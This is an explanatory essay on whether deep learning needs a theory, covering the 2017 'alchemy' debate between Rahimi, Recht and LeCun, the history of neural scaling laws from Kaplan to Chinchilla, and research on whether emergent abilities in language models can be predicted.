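# Did scaling up neural networks make a theory of deep learning unnecessary or more urgent?

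## What did the calls for theory say would go wrong without it?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers. Engineers run a training procedure that sets those numbers from examples, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. Deep learning produced most of the advances in image recognition and translation in the 2010s, and every large language model depends on it.

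Nobody has a general explanation of why deep learning works as well as it does. A mathematical or scientific theory would explain and predict how networks train, what they learn and how they perform. In 2017 several well-known researchers publicly complained that the field was proceeding without one. Networks then grew by many orders of magnitude, guided mostly by scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's error to its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. Whether that growth addressed the researchers' complaint depends on what they said would go wrong without a theory.

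### How a network learns

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a long position paper by advocates of theory, break a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters. The task is to make one number small: the loss, L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on the data. For a language model the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. In its simplest form the learning rule is

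θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

∇L is the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, which means someone has to choose it before training starts.

A toy case with one parameter shows why that choice matters. Let the loss be (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3, and start from θ = 0, where the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step goes to 0.6 and later steps approach 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, the second goes back to −1.32, and each step after that is larger than the one before. The safe range is easy to work out by hand here, but nobody can do that for a network with billions of parameters, so engineers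 try values and see what happens.

People want a network to generalize, which means performing well on data it has not seen. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, because a program that had memorized them would score perfectly on them and be useless for anything else.

Older and simpler learning methods had convex losses, shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill was certain to reach the bottom. Theorems also limited how much worse the result could be on new data. The losses of deep networks aren't convex, and the networks often have more parameters than training examples. Simon and colleagues recount that deep networks nonetheless train and generalize better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. An experimenter can record every parameter and gradient at every step, but their interactions are too numerous and complex for anyone to predict the result.

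### The award talk and the reply

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received the "test of time" award at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper on a fast method with well-understood mathematics. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced (2017), an AI news outlet, his point was that alchemy and machine learning both work up to a point.

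Much of the talk concerned how easily gradient descent, the learning rule above, goes wrong. In one example, a change in how a piece of software rounded numbers wrecked a colleague's training run. In two others, from the public bug reports of Google's TensorFlow library, adding up the same numbers in a different order led training to a drastically different solution. Rahimi also showed that gradient descent could fail to settle at a minimum even on a two-layer network. He said that everyone relied on batch normalization, a trick that rescales the values passing between layers, without understanding it.

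Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research and a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also complained that researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked, because no theorem guaranteed that their training would converge. He compared keeping to methods one can analyse to looking for lost car keys under the street light. He said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, he should work on improving it.

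Rahimi agreed with some of this. In *Response to Yann LeCun* he wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the problem was teaching. He argued that experts like LeCun had built up intuitions over thousands of experiments, and that newcomers could acquire them only by doing the same. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that people could pass on. Rahimi and Recht were blunter in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted within days of the talk, where they wrote that the most important part of rigor was better experiments, not more mathematical theory.

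So the two sides were partly talking past each other, as *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, noted. The history LeCun cited is a good argument against refusing to use methods one can't prove things about, but Rahimi hadn't proposed that. He had given LeCun some reason to think so, though, by saying on stage that he missed the "rigor police" of earlier conferences, a phrase the addendum admits "backfired". A computer scientist who teaches cryptography took a third position in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He granted LeCun's point for anyone with a practical goal, but defended looking under the street light for anyone who wants to map the terrain, since it makes sense to start a map where one can see.

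### Four claims that run together

People who cite the alchemy talk tend to take one of four warnings from it: without theory, progress would stall, practice would be wasteful and fragile, systems people depend on would be unsafe, or the field would not be a science. Rahimi and Recht did not give all four warnings.

The calls for theory did not predict that progress would stall without it. The addendum asks for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and Rahimi told LeCun that alchemical methods speed the field up. The closest he came to predicting a stall was in *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper he wrote with three colleagues the following spring. It pointed to cases where loose experimental standards had slowed progress, and the remedy it proposed was better testing. I suspect people read a prediction of a stall into the word "alchemy"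 because alchemists never made gold.

The essay *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, from the ChatGPT period, argues that the comparison fails because alchemists achieved nothing, while AI had produced GPT-4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair reply to a prediction that AI would fail, but Rahimi had said from the start that alchemy worked.

The talk, by contrast, was mainly about waste and fragility. *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), a forum post with a viewer's notes from the day after, records Rahimi complaining of "brittle optimization techniques" applied to loss surfaces nobody understands. The addendum traces the brittleness to engineers adjusting a network's design until the usual optimizer can train it. A better optimizer, one that lowers the training error faster, may then do worse on new data because the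 design suits the old one. As a result, engineers can't improve either the design or the optimizer without disrupting the other. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* adds the statistical worry that researchers who run many variants and report the best are in effect testing many hypotheses and publishing the one that succeeded by chance.

The evidence in Rahimi and Recht's talk was weaker than their argument. They withdrew part of it after a colleague traced the rounding failure to a software bug, in which a setting had gone from 0.999 to exactly 1 and made the program divide by zero. The two-layer example was stronger. A critic had objected that its condition number, a measure of how unevenly a problem stretches in different directions, was an extreme 10²⁰, but Rahimi and Recht found similar behaviour at 10⁵. These examples show that training can break, but they don't measure how much time or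 money the field was losing.

Rahimi did make the safety claim, though briefly. He told the audience that alchemy was fine for photo sharing, but that engineers were now building systems for health care and public debate. Recht said in an interview the next year that researchers need to know where failures come from to build reliable systems. Later calls for theory also cited alignment failures, in which a model pursues or expresses something its developers did not intend. Simon and colleagues give another safety argument, that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

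Rahimi and Recht's criticism of the field as a science was narrower than their readers'. They said that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks, the standard tests on which systems compete, and they wanted controlled experiments like those in physics. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) made a similar argument about trust, warning that psychology had lost some of its authority because of poor experimental standards. Later versions of the charge went further. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, raises the question of whether scientists who hand their work to black boxes are giving up the scientific method. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist quoted in *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy*, says that the people building AI don't care about the mechanisms at all, an accusation Rahimi and Recht had not made.

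### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding" is used as loosely here as "alchemy". It can mean at least four things, and a researcher can have any one of them without the others.

A proven guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, training will converge or the error on new data will not exceed some limit. Its strength is that it covers the worst case, but for the same reason it may provide little information about the typical case.

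A predictive mathematical model of training is meant to calculate what will actually happen rather than the worst case, usually for aggregate quantities such as the loss. Simon and colleagues call the effort to build such models "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe a gas without following each molecule. One of their examples is a rule, derived by considering infinitely wide networks, that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

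Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to experiments, much as Kepler fit his laws of planetary motion to observations long before Newton explained them. Researchers can use such a formula to make good predictions without knowing why it holds or where it will stop holding.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal features and computations that produce a trained model's output. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative, more like biology than physics. Researchers can find a mechanism in a trained network without explaining why training produced it.

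Rahimi and Recht called for "simple experiments, simple theorems," which would mostly yield measured regularities and small predictive models. They were not asking for a guarantee on every system, and explaining how trained networks work internally was a separate problem. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, his *Science* report on the dispute, Hutson also distinguished the alchemy problem from the black-box problem.

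So neither side can easily claim the later success of scaling. If only theorems count as theory, the field made a lot of progress without it. But researchers find a scaling law by varying one quantity at a time and recording the result, which is close to what was requested in the addendum. LeCun can just as fairly point out that practitioners had to build the networks before anyone could measure them.

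### What would settle each claim

The claim that progress would stall without theory is the easiest to test. It would be right if gains had stopped while spending on data and compute kept rising, and had resumed only after someone found a theoretical explanation. Sustained gains without such an explanation refute it. A defender may still argue that theory would have made progress faster, but a record of progress can't settle that. Testing it requires comparing teams that used a theoretical result with teams that did not.

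Expensive failed runs that a theory could have prevented would support the claim that working without one wastes money. So would settings derived from theory that beat trial and error on the same budget. The claim fails if a few cheap experiments on small models save just as much. A failed run proves little by itself, because the cause may be something a theory of learning would not have caught, such as the rounding bug.

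A failure supports the safety claim if ordinary testing missed it and a better understanding of the training, or of the model's internals, would have revealed it beforehand. Harm alone is not enough, since well-understood machines hurt people too. A long record of testing, monitoring and repair keeping failures tolerable while the mechanism stayed unknown would count against the claim. Even accurate forecasts of the loss have almost no bearing on it, because a model can predict text very well and still behave badly.

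Whether deep learning is a science depends partly on how the word is defined, but part of the question can be tested. Simon and colleagues ask for quantitative predictions that repeatable experiments can confirm or refute, with clear limits on where they apply. The charge that the field is not a science would be weaker if researchers predicted more results before measuring them and fewer of their explanations failed controlled tests. In 2026, Simon and colleagues believe that a science is emerging, and they have a research programme to promote, but they also write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

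## How well do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

The strongest argument that deep learning never needed a theory is that engineers learned to forecast the result of a training run before paying for it. They trained a series of small models, fitted a line to the losses and extended it to the size they could afford, without needing to know why the line was straight. If such forecasts are reliable, they prevent much of the waste that Rahimi complained about, at little cost.

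Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical argument for the same view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarizes the essay as describing a pattern across seventy years of AI research, in which programs built on human knowledge of a problem did well for a while, then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

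Sutton's essay criticized building human knowledge about chess or speech into programs by hand. It is a weak argument against a mathematical theory of how general learning methods work, because the history of chess programs has little bearing on whether such a theory would be useful. The essay does support relying on compute and data over clever design, and scaling laws let people estimate how much improvement to expect from that approach.

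### The first curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported their measurements in December 2017, the month of Rahimi's talk. They worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They cut large training sets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and at each size searched for the model that did best on held-out examples. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In every case the error followed a power law over a wide range:

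ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error on new data, m is the number of training examples and α is a constant that depends on the problem. The exponent β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls as m grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by a fixed amount, a power law is a straight line and β is its slope.

Theorists had also derived power laws, mostly with an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues usually found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. The exponent was −0.299 for speech recognition, about −0.128 for translation and −0.0656 for word prediction. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of −0.5, but nearly 39,000 times as much with −0.0656.

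Better designs lowered the loss without making it fall faster with scale. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same scaling exponent. In models that predict single characters, a different optimizer cut the loss by about 5% but barely changed the exponent. A company that wanted steady improvement therefore had good reason to buy more data and processors.

The curves also helped find faults. When the word and character models drifted off the line on larger datasets, Hestness and colleagues suspected their settings, and raising the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the learning rate usually closed much of the gap. They could do this without knowing why the line held, but they still asked theorists for an explanation, because steepening the line would help far more than another design that only shifts it.

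### What a 10% improvement costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned these curves into a plan for building language models. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and they studied the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models since. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training text, up to 23 billion tokens of it, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted three formulas:

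L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The formulas for N and D apply when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the formula for C assumes that engineers divide compute between model and data in the best way. N₀, D₀ and C₀ set the height of each line. They depend on how text is split into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them. The compute trend held as compute grew by a factor of 100 million. Changing the network's shape, even by a factor of 40 in the ratio of width to depth, only slightly affected the loss.

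With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss by 10% requires increasing compute by a factor k for which k^−0.05 = 0.9, so k = 0.9^−20, or about 8.2. Cutting it by another 10% requires another factor of 8.2, or about 68 times the original compute in total. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Progress at this rate is predictable but very expensive, which is why models grew by orders of magnitude.

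The formulas could not hold for ever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas contradict each other at large scale, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen near 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of about ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. By 2021 DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within that range.

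### Two answers to the same question

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so doubling the model's size means halving the text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

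Developers acted on this. OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG all had far more parameters than earlier models but were trained on roughly the same amount of text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
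| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row is the correction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes on each. The losses for each budget traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley was the best size. In another they trained every size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They also fitted one formula to all the final losses:

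L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is 1.69, an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. A/N^0.34 is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^0.28 is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, D. A and B are fitted constants, 406.4 and 410.7. The three methods estimate that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had 0.73. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate.

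The formula gives Gopher a penalty of 0.05 for limited size and 0.25 for limited text, so DeepMind had put too much of its compute into size and too little into text. Chinchilla used the same compute, but its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with Gopher's 1.99. A model with half Chinchilla's parameters and half its text (35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens) would also have a predicted loss of 1.99. By this estimate, DeepMind could have matched Gopher with a quarter of the compute. Gopher's larger size also makes it more expensive to use.

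Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely, which may explain part of the gap, since the two changes together had helped in a trial on a small model. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by giving two models the same budget of 10²¹ operations and the same training settings. The model sized by their rule, with 2.8 billion parameters, finished with a lower loss than the one sized by the earlier rule, with 4.74 billion.

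### Where the mistake came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they were. This made small budgets appear to favour smaller models, so the estimated best model size rose too steeply with budget. Kaplan and colleagues had called the schedule "mostly irrelevant" after testing it on a model with only 3 million parameters.

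*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) argues that this explanation was incomplete and traces much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. A language model contains a table, the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of the parameter count N because the curves looked cleaner without it. This hardly matters in a large model, such as their 1.5-billion-parameter one, where the embedding would add about 5%. But one of their small models, with two layers of width 128, has about 6.4 million parameters in the embedding and about 0.4 million elsewhere. Leaving out the embedding makes the small models look far smaller than they are, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The two laws agree at small scale when parameters are counted the same way.

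*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) deliberately recreated the mistake. Its experiments copied the original batch size and learning-rate schedule, left the network's last layer out of the parameter count, and produced a curve close to the original. That schedule raises the learning rate over the first 1.57 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 78 million parameters should have finished training before the increase ended.

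Another cause was that the 2020 formulas lack the constant E, the level below which loss cannot fall, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off somewhere. Leaving it out causes little error in the middle of the curve but a large error near the end. Their compute formula predicts that cutting loss by 10% takes 8.2 times the compute, whatever the starting point. The later formula predicts that a 10% cut from Chinchilla's loss would take tens of thousands of times the compute, because most of the remaining loss comes from the randomness of text.

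The episode is the best available test of how far to trust a law that nobody can explain. The 2020 law accurately described the small models it came from, but it failed when people used it to plan models a hundred times larger, and the correction took two years. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that without a theory of the scaling laws, it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

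But DeepMind found the mistake by running more experiments, not by proving a theorem. Its causes included a schedule and a counting convention, which a theorist could easily have overlooked too. That supports Rahimi and Recht's demand for better experiments more than it supports a demand for mathematics. Elementary theory did help Hoffmann and colleagues decide which terms to include in their equation. They took its form from classical statistics, which separates the error no predictor can avoid, the constant E, from the error due to a limited model and limited data. Theory did not give them the exponents, which differ from the values near 0.5 in the classical results they cite.

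The corrected law is also uncertain. The range Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the exponent from their fitted formula, 0.454 to 0.455, excludes the estimates from both of their other methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data to re-examine the fit and its confidence intervals. Small differences between exponents lead to large differences in the recommended amount of training data when the law is extrapolated to much larger models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the three methods recommend about 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens.

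### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made the most impressive prediction in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its engineers trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where a and b are fitted numbers, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. They used the formula to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own computer code that was not in the training data. They say that they made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its partial results, and that it was highly accurate.

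This forecast is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because it could have failed. It was also useful to the engineers, who had to know in advance that their method would work because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI announced the forecast after the run was over and did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The predictability also depended on infrastructure and optimization methods that OpenAI says it developed to behave the same way at every scale, and the power law holds only for models that engineers have trained properly.

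### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Predicting a model's loss is different from predicting what the model can do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore divide the "scaling hypothesis" into a weak form, in which loss on new data falls as a power law in compute, and a strong form, in which new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

The weak form is easy to test because it would be false if the loss stopped falling as developers added compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin expect the exponent to be between 0.1 and 0.35 in size, but that range is too narrow. They base it on the Baidu experiments, which varied the amount of data, and OpenAI's exponent for compute was already 0.05. Experiments can test the shape of the curve and the forecasts people make from it, and the weak form has done well on both.

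Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak form uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. They argue that no test could refute the strong form as its supporters usually state it. Those supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so they can always respond to a disappointing model by asking for a larger one. The objection is fair to this vague version of the hypothesis, but a prediction that a specific ability will appear at a specific amount of compute would be testable.

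An argument about compression connects the two forms. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. For example, a model would better predict the end of a proof or a detective story if it could follow the reasoning. If Sutskever is right, a model's understanding grows as its loss falls, so the weak form gives some support to the strong one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reply that learning theory at best favours simple predictors, and that researchers themselves add the step from a simple predictor to a simulation of the world.

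So the success of the forecasts supports the case against theory less than it first seems to. Sutton's history and the fitted curves make it reasonable to expect that more compute will keep lowering the loss, but the curves did not predict the useful abilities that companies hoped to get for their money.

### What the formulas leave out

Forecasting a model's abilities is a separate problem from forecasting its loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in a model's abilities, just as you can't tell from smooth economic growth which technologies are behind it. Chinchilla, for example, had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection, but it did worse on four of 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics (32% to Gopher's 37% in the latter). Some of these differences may be chance, since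 each subject has a limited number of questions.

The formulas also leave out a model's behaviour, such as how often it produces toxic language. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. They concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of the loss, which means that even a perfect forecast of Chinchilla's loss would have been almost no help in predicting how often it produced insults.

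The numbers were also fitted to particular data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a different web collection and on computer code, and the exponents for the best model size were 0.50 and 0.53, which is good evidence that the even split carries over to other kinds of text. But they limited the conclusion to models that go through their training data no more than once. They project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla was trained on. A developer who runs out of text has to repeat it or generate more, and the experiments behind the law covered neither.

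Even an accurate scaling formula can lead developers to the wrong model size if they want something other than the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Twenty tokens per parameter achieves that loss, but some developers deliberately train small models on much more text. This makes training more expensive but gives them a model that is cheaper to run, which is worthwhile if millions of people will use it. The formulas also describe only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and which uses a growing share of compute.

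By 2026 technical writers were claiming less for scaling laws than enthusiasts often do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses the power law as its basic description of how loss falls, and says the law often holds over large but finite ranges. Because the slope can differ between ranges, the text treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the largest models of 2026 still follow the power law, because developers seldom publish the loss and compute figures needed to check.

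## Can the abilities of larger models be predicted?

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still has to guess what the model will be able to do. The guess is easy if abilities improve as smoothly as the loss. But if they appear suddenly at sizes nobody foresaw, a larger model could acquire a useful or dangerous skill without warning, even when its loss was forecast accurately.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

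Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that extrapolating from the results of smaller models could not have predicted such an ability. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score stays near random guessing and then rises sharply.

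They collected cases from published tests of several families of models. Most of these cases involved few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples before the question without training the model further. The table lists some of the sizes at which abilities first appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
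| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Maths word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is the best example of experts failing to predict an ability. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test, Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute.

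However, abilities don't always appear at the sizes in the table. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to guessing, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different design may explain this. In one study, training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Predicting when an ability will appear therefore requires considering a model's design and training as well as its size.

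Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the definition is too broad. Children can't talk at first and later can, so by this standard nearly every human ability is emergent. They prefer to call an ability emergent only if it appears sharply and nobody could easily have predicted when it would appear. A change can be sharp but still predictable, as when water boils suddenly at a known temperature.

### How a steady gain can look like a leap

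In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of the leaps in ability were produced by the way researchers scored the models' answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

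| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.30 between the first two rows and by only 0.15 between the last two. Yet the share of fully correct answers rises by about 11 percentage points in the first step and 49 in the second. Someone who saw only the last column would think the third model had acquired an ability that the first lacked.

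A small test makes the illusion stronger. The first model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing unable to do the task at all.

Scaling laws describe how loss changes as models grow. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss). If the loss on these answers falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly too, but p¹⁰ can still rise sharply.

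Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They used the four models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly when they required the whole answer to be right, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement with size when they counted how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than it would have by guessing. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and even a gradual rise looks abrupt when no sizes in between are tested.

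Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the leaps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these leaps appeared under two scoring methods, the exact match described above and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring gives a model a point only if it assigns the right option the highest probability, so a rise in that probability doesn't change the score until it exceeds the others. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two methods. More convincingly, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the leaps they examined disappeared.

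"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also shows that the choice of measure can create leaps where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks of different sizes were trained to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When the measure counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild pictures appeared suddenly.

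Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores hadn't moved, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the errors on different tokens aren't independent, and wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

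### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues disputed the Brier score result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They saved copies of their models during training and tested them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the models gave the correct option and by the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. They therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that only models with a lower loss have.

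This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, since two of the three measures are continuous, but weaker evidence that the jumps are unpredictable. If the threshold is a level of loss, a developer who has found it with one model can use a scaling law to estimate when another model trained on the same data will reach it. But someone has to find the threshold first, and they can't predict it from the flat performance that comes before it.

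Networks can also change abruptly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same point in training. The scoring method is unlikely to have caused the jump, because several unrelated continuous measures changed together. However, the result concerns changes within one training run, and a jump in vocabulary is much less than a useful new skill.

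Chance is a more serious problem for forecasters. A network starts training with random parameter values, generated from a number called the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size with different seeds either solve the task reliably or fail completely. Larger models succeed more often. The paper studies Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. It traces sudden gains in performance to the moment in training when a model learned the relevant attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one.

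Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a task. Averaged over many training runs with different random seeds, the success rate rises smoothly with size. But a graph with only one model at each size shows a sudden jump between a model that happened to fail and one that happened to succeed, and better scoring can't remove it. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once would know, at best, the odds that it will gain the ability. The models studied were all tiny by current standards, so it's unclear how much chance matters at the largest sizes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims that researchers can forecast such jumps for individual seeds. If other groups confirm this, chance would be less of an obstacle to prediction than it now seems.

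### When only a perfect answer is useful

A practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that when people need the whole answer to be right, exact match measures the ability they care about, and the sudden improvement is real for them. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with one wrong digit in ten. Counting wrong tokens gives a smoother curve partly because it ignores how the answer will be used. If the right answer is 1,234, then 1,235 and 9,234 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

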